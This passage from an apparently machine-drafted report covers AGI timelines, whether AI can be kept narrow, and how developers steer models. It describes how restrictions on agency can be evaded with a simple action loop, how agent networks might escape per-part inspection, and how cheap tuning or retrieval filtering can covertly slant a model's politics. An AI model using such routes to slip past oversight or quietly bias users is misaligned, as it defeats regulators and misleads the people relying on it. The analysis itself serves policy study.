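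To get a date for AGI from any of these, a forecaster has to assume several more things, starting with a steady relationship between how long a task takes a human and how hard it is for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to OpenAI's o1 (40 minutes) falls in that easier range. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to steady, so Fithian's result casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

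The tasks would also have to resemble other work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself acknowledges. Unlike a manager's job, METR's tasks are all scored by a program, involve no other agents, rarely have tight resource limits, and seldom carry a heavy penalty for mistakes.

Finally, the ability to complete tasks of some length would have to amount to general intelligence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that even for programming, nobody knows which horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite one would. A model that completed year-long programming projects but could not learn to edit a magazine would still be narrow in this report's sense.

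### The case for arrival within years

The argument for an early date starts with AI's steady improvement. Greenblatt put METR's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which suggests progress sped up. The acceleration is smaller across many benchmarks. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

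The improvement also doesn't seem to depend on one technique. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that most of the gains of 2025 came without larger training runs. They inferred that developers still have clever techniques to find and that further gains are more likely than a plateau.

It is harder to show that success on tests carries over to other work. For METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI, a task that calls for judgement, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But on tasks that a computer can check, some capabilities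 continued to grow exponentially.

Figures from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR had already estimated a 12-hour horizon for a model released in February. Success rates in OpenAI's data ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

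Naam is right about the level of the time horizon, but his claim about its growth is less well supported. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, so the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. If b is about 0.8, as it was for GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every four months. That matches the growth rate on METR's chart, though from a much lower start. Naam finds far slower growth at 80% success, which may mean that reliability is improving less than the 50% figure suggests. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

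Forecasters who expect AGI soonest also assume that AI will speed up its own development. The inputs to their forecasts are uncertain. In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that a 20-fold speed-up would let a company do without human programmers. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the 20-fold speed-up in spring 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, puts it in late 2027.

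But those surveys put the current speed-up at 4 times, while a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its study was biased downward, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The November forecasts rest on METR's later work inside Anthropic, which found that the speed of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the public version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check it.

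### The case for delay or a plateau

Developers may run short of useful data. They have already used much of the good text on the web, and generated practice problems can make up for the shortage only where a computer can check the answers. Lifland guesses that including data in his group's model would make its predicted dates "a bit" later, mainly where generated data are hard to rely on. Optimists answer that models don't need practice in everything if general skills carry over, but METR's judgement tasks cast doubt on whether they do.

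Compute and electricity also limit progress. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that some recent gains came from increases that developers can't repeat. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. It can raise that amount almost a hundredfold while only about doubling its total training compute. After that, the next tenfold increase needs more than five times the data centres and power, and each later one needs more than nine times. Progress could then slow even if every method worked as well as before. Bengio and colleagues' point about clever techniques partly answers this, because better methods get more from the same compute. However, Greenblatt observed that large increases in reinforcement learning, and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, had produced no very large jumps by August 2025.

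The cost of using AI for long tasks may also rise faster than its ability to do them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and METR estimated the budget below which each model was better value than human labour. The highest was $3,300, and two older models made no real progress. METR calls the human figure very uncertain, and newer models may do better, but the results fit its earlier finding that agents fall behind people as tasks get harder and budgets grow.

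Yann LeCun's objection is more basic. He thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text, while people and animals learn how the physical world behaves by watching it and acting in it. If he is right, more data and compute will produce better language models but not general intelligence. Astra learned the hidden rules of unfamiliar games by acting, which counts against the strongest version of his view. He could still be right about physical work, but this report's definition of AGI doesn't require physical work. Even if language models are the wrong route, they might do enough research to help people find the right one, which makes his argument weaker evidence for a late date.

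### How earlier forecasts fared

Broad panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress on problems with checkable answers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for 169 forecasters in 2022. According to the institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a new model came close to that before the survey closed.

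Specialists have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. In early 2025 Greenblatt thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours.

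*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. One commenter in tdo's thread read the scenario's graph as showing a 4-hour horizon at 80% success for the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute put the actual figure at 1.5 hours in April 2026, although a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model raised it to just over 3 hours in May. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the scenario's timeline, had expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected.

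The group's forecasts have since changed. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, even his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the research speed-up that the group inferred from METR's work in November. Forecasts this sensitive to new evidence are useful summaries of it, but their exact years are too unstable to plan around.

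Expert surveys have moved less over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent put even odds on high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The 2026 panel's conditional median is still 2050, even though AI has improved enormously since then. Different people answered differently worded questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence, which is a reason not to treat the stability of the expert median as evidence that it is right.

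### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of the disagreement is only about how to define AGI. Brockman leaves the definition to users, while the panel requires near-top performance in every office occupation. This report's definition requires neither 90th-percentile skill nor a low price, so AGI in this sense could arrive well before the panel's version.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will beat top experts at virtually every task. That is a higher bar than the panel's, apart from the panel's limit on cost, yet Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach it decades before the panel expects its own bar to be met. Part of the gap comes from their assumption that nobody slows development down. Most of the rest is a factual disagreement about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgement, and whether AI's help with research will keep speeding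 up progress.

Researchers can test both the early and the late forecasts for general intelligence. If OpenAI's agents start completing week-long projects that its staff need done, and METR's staff start finding AI-designed evaluations useful, a date around 2050 will be hard to defend. If progress on this kind of work stalls while benchmark scores keep rising, the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 will lose their main support.

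## Could advanced AI stay narrow, by economics or by choice?

The forecasts for general AI assume that developers will keep trying to build it and that nobody will stop them. But customers might prefer cheap specialized systems, or governments and companies might decide not to build general ones. Economics will probably keep many AI products narrow, but companies now make those products from models that are getting broader. Most political proposals would limit how skilled or independent AI becomes, but not the range of tasks it can do. Narrow systems can also do very general work when linked together.

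### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) made the fullest case for a future of limited systems, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. Drexler argued that nobody would need the single agent many writers on advanced AI had imagined, one that would pursue its own goals, redesign itself and grow steadily more capable.

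His argument starts with AI research, which is a set of tasks: choosing a design, training it, testing it, collecting complaints from users. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and AI development will then speed itself up. But this doesn't require any system to modify itself. One stable system helps design another, engineers test the result, and customers use it. The finished product, such as a translation service, doesn't need the ability to design AI systems.

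Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, with each service as a tile that covers part of it. Broader services are larger tiles. When a customer's request falls into a gap, a development service makes a new tile, so the first customer waits longer and pays more. Given time, a collection that includes this development service could cover everything a general agent could. Drexler concludes that the agent would add risk and almost no value. He also thinks the collection would be easier to check, because engineers could test each part separately and have independent systems criticise one another's work.

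However, only the individual services in this future are narrow. Drexler treats the "C" in his acronym, CAIS, as equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and a collection of services that can supply any new skill on request fits the phrase "or learn to do" quite well. His way of organising general ability may well be safer, but the ability is still general. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can build almost anything would make AGI agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build them "unless actively prevented".

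### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report came out just before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and the systems he had in view supported the claim, because developers had built their image classifiers, translators and Go programs separately. With language models, a developer now trains one broad model first, often called a foundation model, and then adapts it to particular jobs.

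For example, suppose it costs $10 million to train a specialist from scratch, while a broad model costs $800 million and each adaptation of it costs $1 million. Specialists are then cheaper for up to 88 tasks, but for a thousand tasks they cost $10 billion, while the broad model and its adaptations cost $1.8 billion. Once the broad model exists, adapting it to another task costs a tenth as much as training a specialist, so companies may automate many tasks quickly, rather than gradually as Drexler's picture suggests.

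Narrow products still cost less to run, because a large model is expensive every time it answers. A company that only wants to sort invoices can shrink a broad model into a small one that does little else. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect this cost advantage to continue. They argue that a frontier model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, and that a specialized model may stay slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall a long way.

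The likely result is many narrow products made from a few broad models. Drexler was right about the products. But after a developer makes a narrow model from a broad one, the broad model stays in the data centre with its full range of abilities, so customers who choose narrow products do nothing to keep the original narrow. A flaw in the broad model may also turn up in everything made from it.

### Why tools turn into agents

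Drexler's services would leave the important decisions to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this arrangement is unstable. He uses Holden Karnofsky's distinction, in which tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool only displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it shows a route but doesn't drive the car. Agency is separate from generality (a program that bids in auctions is a narrow agent), but if Gwern is right, one of the main limits on Drexler's services would not last.

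His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a human reviewer accounts for half the time that a decision takes, and the AI's half becomes ten times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

If human review takes half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. Once the AI does its half ten times faster, review takes up 91% of the remaining time, so removing the reviewer becomes more tempting as the AI improves. Reviewers can also start to make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

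Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, when to use more computation on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also answer a question without acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

That proof compares the best possible systems and ignores the harm mistakes cause. A hospital may reasonably prefer a slower system whose prescriptions a doctor checks. Drexler, making a similar point, accepts that armies and traders will hand over decisions where reaction time matters, but thinks leaders have little reason to hand over strategic ones, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. This is persuasive for decisions like closing a factory or starting a war, but much less so for ordinary office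 work, where most errors are easy to reverse and a reviewer costs more than the occasional mistake.

A better technical reply to Gwern is that language models get most of their ability from predicting text, which involves no actions, so the most intelligent part of a system could remain a tool. But turning that part into an agent takes only a harness, which developers now supply for models such as Astra. So far the market has moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. If Anyone Builds It's page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, written by critics of the industry, explains that users want agents and that building them "makes business sense".

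A tool AI's advice can also lead people to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes someone who asks a tool AI for the best plan their resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. The person can refuse, but would have to keep rejecting good advice to keep the AI a tool.

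### Specialisation through competition

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that specialized systems will perform better than general ones as well as cost less. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which they state loosely as saying that no single algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the exact version for search in 1997. It is stronger than the loose version, but less relevant to the argument than it sounds.

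Take a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores, and let f be a function that gives each option a score. A search algorithm examines one new option at a time. It may use the scores it has seen to choose the next option, but it never examines the same one twice. After m steps it has a list of scores, d. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible function f

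P is the probability that the algorithm produces exactly that list. Since the sums match for every list, the two algorithms also perform equally well on average by any measure that depends only on the scores they find.

An example with three boxes shows this. Each box is empty or holds a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements, and a player may open two boxes. One player opens the left box and then the middle one. A second player uses a method that looks cleverer. She opens the middle box first, then the left one if the middle was empty or the right one if it held a coin. Both players find at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, and no other method does better or worse.

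But suppose that whoever fills the boxes always puts a coin in the left one. The first player now finds a coin on her first try every time, while the second does so only half the time. The theorem holds only if every arrangement counts equally, and most of the functions it averages over have no pattern. Real tasks do have patterns, and they share many of them. An algorithm could therefore beat its rivals on every task that anyone cares about and still only match them on average, because it does worse on functions without patterns. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a specialist, which does exactly as well over all functions as a generalist or a random guesser.

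The theorem therefore doesn't favour narrow systems. Legg and Hutter's universal measure, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as infeasible, gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones, so the theorem doesn't refute even that measure.

Their argument from finite resources is more practical. If a developer divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets almost none. But human work is a finite set of tasks, and training for one can help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that tasks can also interfere with each other when they compete for space in the same model. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded because its designers focused entirely on one problem. The experiments on transfer give them some support, since gains from later training mostly stayed close to the training tasks.

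They allow one exception, which weakens their case considerably. A broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialists of its own and sent each question to the right one, as some language models already do. Such a system would be specialised internally, but customers would still see one product that does nearly everything, and whoever controlled it would control all the specialists inside it.

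Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They leave open who decides which tasks are useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues base the idea on their claim that humans aren't general either. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is bad at chess compared with computers, and that people don't notice all the things they can't learn. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered an earlier version of this claim in December 2025 by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk agreed with him. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could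 in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides are right about the question they have chosen, since people can't learn everything but can learn an enormous amount. Control depends on whether an overseer can list in advance what a system might do. For Stockfish, a chess engine, the list is short. No such list exists for a machine that can quickly learn any important task, even if it can currently only predict how proteins fold, because its owner could direct it to design a virus next month. Such a machine would be superhuman AGI by any definition that counts learning.

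Outsiders have time to notice an AI learning a new skill if it takes a year and a data centre, but not if it takes an afternoon. A company could also keep the fast-learning system in its laboratory and sell only specialist systems with fixed weights, which is close to what Drexler proposed. A regulator could then check that each product was narrow, but the laboratory's own system would not be narrow.

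### Restraint by policy

If competition doesn't keep AI narrow, people might choose to. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes banning systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. The ban would still allow systems with one of these properties, such as AlphaGo, and, under stricter management, systems with two. For example, a highly intelligent adviser on every subject would be legal as long as it took no action by itself.

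Inspectors could probably catch someone who trained a forbidden model from scratch, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Aguirre wants caps on compute and chips with built-in security features, which could, for instance, report a chip's location or disable it when a licence ran out. But anyone with a legal model that is both general and intelligent could easily add autonomy later by writing a harness that lets it act, and that would use too little extra compute to attract attention. The rule also has to define how much autonomy is too much, now that Astra can work for 40 minutes on a task.

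The best-known call for restraint would limit how skilled AI becomes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, to the Trump ally Steve Bannon. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would not cover AI that only matches people on those tasks.

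The statement includes no test for which systems a ban would cover. An obvious test, whether a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything, would come too late because somebody would already have built the system. An enforceable ban would need an earlier trigger, such as the size of a training run or the share of AI research that AI does.

Politicians have started to propose bans on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026. He adds that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced similar legislation in the United States. A coalition also calls for a halt in the *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (The News International, 2026), which would forbid AI that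 copies itself or resists being switched off.

The companies have proposed something milder. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Altman and Brockman asked AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also called for limits. Limits of this kind would govern the pace of progress beyond human level, which presupposes general AI.

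In 2025 Bengio proposed a design that restricts agency, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals. Its knowledge could be as broad as anyone liked. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer. The system could also monitor other AI agents by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

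A law based on this question-answering design would forbid agents, but people could easily evade it. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. A few lines of code can automate that loop and turn the question-answerer into an agent. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may see long chains of related questions in its logs, arriving faster than a person could type them. But if the user runs a private copy, nobody else would see the loop.

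Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is unusual in proposing to limit the range of tasks an AI can do. In November 2025 he set out a plan for superintelligence in particular domains, beginning with medicine, as an alternative to an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Outsiders could easily test whether the medical system stays within its domain by asking it to write software or plan an advertising campaign. A refusal wouldn't prove that the system is narrow, though. If the developer made it from a broad model, the other abilities may still be in the weights, and further tuning could bring them back. The plan is also one company's strategy, which Microsoft can change without outside approval.

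Respecting any of these limits costs money. Suppose two companies agree to sell only limited systems, and each earns 10 a year while both keep the agreement. If one breaks it, that company earns 15 and the other earns 4. If both break it, each earns 8. Each company earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 8 instead of 10.

A fine can change this if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least 5. A fine of about 5.6 is enough if inspectors catch 90% of cheats, but it has to be 50, or five years' honest earnings, if they catch 10%. This is a strong reason to prefer rules about large training runs, which are hard to hide, to rules about how people use a model they already have. The problem is worse between countries, because nobody can make the United States or China pay a fine.

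Aguirre argues that the prize of 15 is an illusion. He expects people to lose control of such systems, so a race between the United States and China would only decide which country superintelligence takes over first. Leaders who believed this would hold back without the threat of a fine. Leaders who expect to control what they build will think the prize is worth cheating for, so restraint by policy depends heavily on which belief leaders hold.

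### Narrow parts and a general whole

Suppose the law permits only narrow AI services. A furniture maker whose timber supplier has gone bankrupt can use four of them. One searches for documents, one writes and runs programs, one turns goals into schedules, and one negotiates within limits the customer sets. None can do another's job. A fifth program, the coordinator, divides a request into parts, sends each part to a service and checks the results.

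The owner asks for a new supplier. The search service returns 40 price lists in different units and currencies, and the coding service writes a program to make them comparable. The planner works out how much timber the workshop needs and when. The negotiator bargains with the three cheapest firms. One offers a good price but can only deliver in two loads, so the coordinator sends the problem back to the planner, which rearranges the production schedule. The owner receives a draft contract that no single service could have produced.

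The next day, the same services organise a charity's vaccination campaign without any further training. Then a contract arrives in Finnish, which none of them can read. The search service finds a translation service, and the coding service writes the software to connect it. The network now has a new skill, although the weights of every part are the same as before.

Tomašev and colleagues call the end point of this process "patchwork AGI". They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents, just as a company can do things that no single employee can. Shared communication standards already let agents find and use one another's skills. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better coordinator. People might also be part of the network, doing small jobs that the agents assign them.

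Networks have weaknesses that a single system may avoid. If a job takes 20 steps and each step is 95% reliable, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time, assuming errors are independent. But if the coordinator catches and repairs four errors out of five, each step becomes 99% reliable and the job succeeds 82% of the time. Adding a fairly good checker therefore helps more than slightly improving the parts.

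However, *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), which models populations of agents mathematically, finds a "cognitive floor" below which coordination does not help. Crude agents can sustain the two roles of programmer and reviewer, but not a whole organisation.

A sceptic could also object that the coordinator in the example has to understand timber, vaccines and contracts well enough to divide up the work and judge the results. A developer would probably use a frontier language model for this, and the network would then be general because one of its parts was. Drexler describes a simpler way to route work, in which a program represents tasks and services as long lists of numbers, places similar ones close together, and sends each task to the nearest service. The program can match a stated task to a supplier, but it can't decide what the tasks are or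 notice a bad answer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might manage without a coordinator if agents hired one another directly. Nobody has shown that this would work across the full range of human tasks, so patchwork AGI made entirely of narrow parts is still a hypothesis. A network with one broad coordinator is much more plausible, and a law that required inspecting only the specialists would miss it.

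Testing each part separately would not be enough in either case, because each of the furniture maker's four services would pass as narrow. A regulator could also test the 11 combinations of two or more that four services can form, but 30 services can form more than a billion. Tomašev and colleagues would instead monitor the network for jobs that no member could do alone, and for groups of agents that keep working together. If the regulator finds such a group, it can break up the furniture maker's network by stopping the coordinator, but this would not work for agents that hire one another directly, because they have no coordinator.

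## How can a small group steer an AI system?

Whether AI stays narrow or becomes general, somebody chooses its aims. A developer or operator can steer a system at seven points, from choosing its training text to directly changing the numbers it calculates as it runs. A handful of people can carry out most of these methods, and one person with a text editor can carry out the easiest. But steering is imprecise. A system prompt may not remove a slant from training, and tuning a model on one topic can change its answers on many others.

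The table gives rough estimates. "Fewest people" means the smallest number of people who could do the work, though a company's own rules may require more people to approve it.

| Means | Who can use it | Fewest people | Cost | Time to take effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | A data team | Very high, if it takes a new training run | Months | Little, unless the developer publishes the data |
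| Tuning on example answers | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer of a tuning service | One to three | Low for a small model | Hours or days | Changed answers |
| Preference training | Mostly whoever holds the weights | One to three for a small model | Low for a small model, high for a frontier model | Hours to weeks | Changed answers |
| Written specification | The developer | A few authors, plus the staff who train to it | Little to write, much more to train to | Weeks or months | The text, if published |
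| System prompt | The developer or operator | One | Almost nothing | Minutes | The text, if published; otherwise changed answers |
| Retrieval | Whoever runs the search | One or a few | Low | Minutes to days | Cited sources, but not omitted ones |
| Internal activations | Whoever runs the weights | One or a few | Low | Hours to prepare, then immediate | Changed answers |

### Training data and example answers

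The developer first chooses the text for the main training run. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that the political slant of this text predicts a model's behaviour on contested topics, as Bladon and Bent recount in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026). Choosing the text is the slowest and most expensive way to steer a model. The data team has to choose it before anyone knows how the model will turn out, and correcting a mistake may take another training run.

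Tuning on example answers is far cheaper. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, towards a political ideology. The right-leaning version used posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and the left-leaning version used posts from Democratic forums on Reddit. A larger model removed irrelevant posts and, for each remaining post, wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones.

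Agiza and colleagues could train the models on a single graphics processor because they left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of added numbers. During training, they gave the models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire that places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They also had GPT-4 score the models' political answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Training on the right-leaning data raised Llama's scores to near 20. Training on posts without the added instructions worked less well.

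The results appear only as charts, and two of the five questions behind GPT-4's scores are identical. The study is therefore better evidence that such tuning works than of how large the effect is.

A group can steer a model by example without having its weights if the developer sells tuning as a service. OpenAI keeps GPT-4.1's weights secret, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, changed the model's political answers by tuning it on 50 to 200 examples at a time.

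### Preference training

In preference training, the trainer supplies comparisons, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The comparisons define a reward, a number that is higher for the kind of answer she prefers. Training raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The best balance between the two has an exact form:

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_original(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

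Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) sets the size of the penalty, and a large β keeps the tuned model close to the original.

Suppose a model gives each of two answers with a probability of 50%. The favoured answer has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The favoured answer then has a weight of 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69, and the other has a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5. Dividing each weight by their total, 4.19, gives new probabilities of about 88% and 12%.

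With β at 0.1, the value Agiza and colleagues used, the same difference in reward would raise the probability of the favoured answer above 99.99%. But rewards have no natural unit, so β values from different projects aren't directly comparable.

The starting probability also matters. If the favoured answer starts at 1%, a β of 0.5 raises it only to about 7%, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Preference training therefore works best for selecting among answers the model already gives fairly often. A trainer who wants a rare answer needs a larger reward or a smaller β, or she can first tune the model on examples of that answer.

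Agiza and colleagues used a method called direct preference optimisation, which runs the formula backwards. It calculates the difference in reward that a change in the odds would imply:

r(A) − r(B) = β · ln(odds of A over B after tuning / odds before)

In the example above, the odds rose from 1 to 7.39, so the difference is 0.5 × ln 7.39 = 1. The algorithm adjusts the weights until preferred answers have a clearly higher implied reward than rejected ones, so it does not need a separate program to predict rewards.

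The larger model wrote both answers in each pair, so the three researchers needed no human raters. One question in the right-leaning set asked how to find credible sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer recommended Fox News and the Heritage Foundation, and the rejected one recommended the *New York Times* and the BBC. The right-leaning set had 2,800 pairs and the left-leaning set had 2,300. Models tuned on these pairs took on the intended slant and wrote more coherent answers than those trained on social media posts.

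Developers' own tuning can also slant a model. Bladon and Bent found this when they compared seven open-weight models, each from a different laboratory, before and after tuning. They gave each model descriptions of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that a habit of choosing the first country named would cancel out.

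Six of the seven models were close to neutral about China before tuning. After tuning, the three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. The largest change was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its odds of favouring China rose 21-fold, from 0.86:1 before tuning to about 18:1 afterwards. In the formula for preference training, a difference in reward of about 1.5 would produce this increase if β were 0.5.

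Seven models are too few to establish a link with nationality, since chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as six to one about one time in eight. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen explain its reasoning before answering, its final choices also split almost evenly, though its probabilities still leaned towards China. The comparison cannot distinguish a deliberate slant from a by-product of tuning for something else, such as politeness.

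### Specifications, system prompts and retrieval

A written specification affects an AI system only if the developer uses it. Staff can write example answers that follow it, or give it to the people or models that compare answers during preference training. A few authors can influence a very large number of comparisons this way.

A specification can also set whose instructions take priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a "chain of command" in which the developer's core rules come first, the operator's instructions next and the user's requests last. Users can sometimes write standing instructions, but these rank below rules that they can't read or change. If the developer publishes its specification, outsiders can compare it with the model's behaviour, but they can't see how staff applied it in training.

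The fastest way to steer an AI system is to change its system prompt. In July 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, revised the prompt of one Grok feature several times within a week. Neumann and colleagues report that most providers keep their prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. Providers have some legitimate reasons for this, such as making it harder for users to get around safety rules.

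A small group that controls retrieval can steer a model by choosing which documents it receives. Many chatbots search the web or a private collection and add the results to the model's input before it answers. Whoever runs the search can rerank the results or exclude a publisher without changing the weights or the system prompt.

Suppose a collection holds ten studies of the minimum wage, five finding that it reduces employment and five finding that it doesn't. If a filter removes the five on one side, the model can accurately summarise every study it receives and still mislead the user. Neumann and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which search results have the least authority. This helps when a web page contains hostile instructions, but not when the selection of true documents is one-sided. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) names retrieval as a possible way to steer models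 but tests only system prompts, so the strength of retrieval's effect is less certain.

### Direct adjustment of activations

While a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. An engineer who can run the weights can change these numbers directly. One simple method is to record the activations for many left-leaning texts and many right-leaning ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction inside the model that separates the two groups. The engineer then adds some multiple of it to the activations h as the model works:

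h_new = h + α · v

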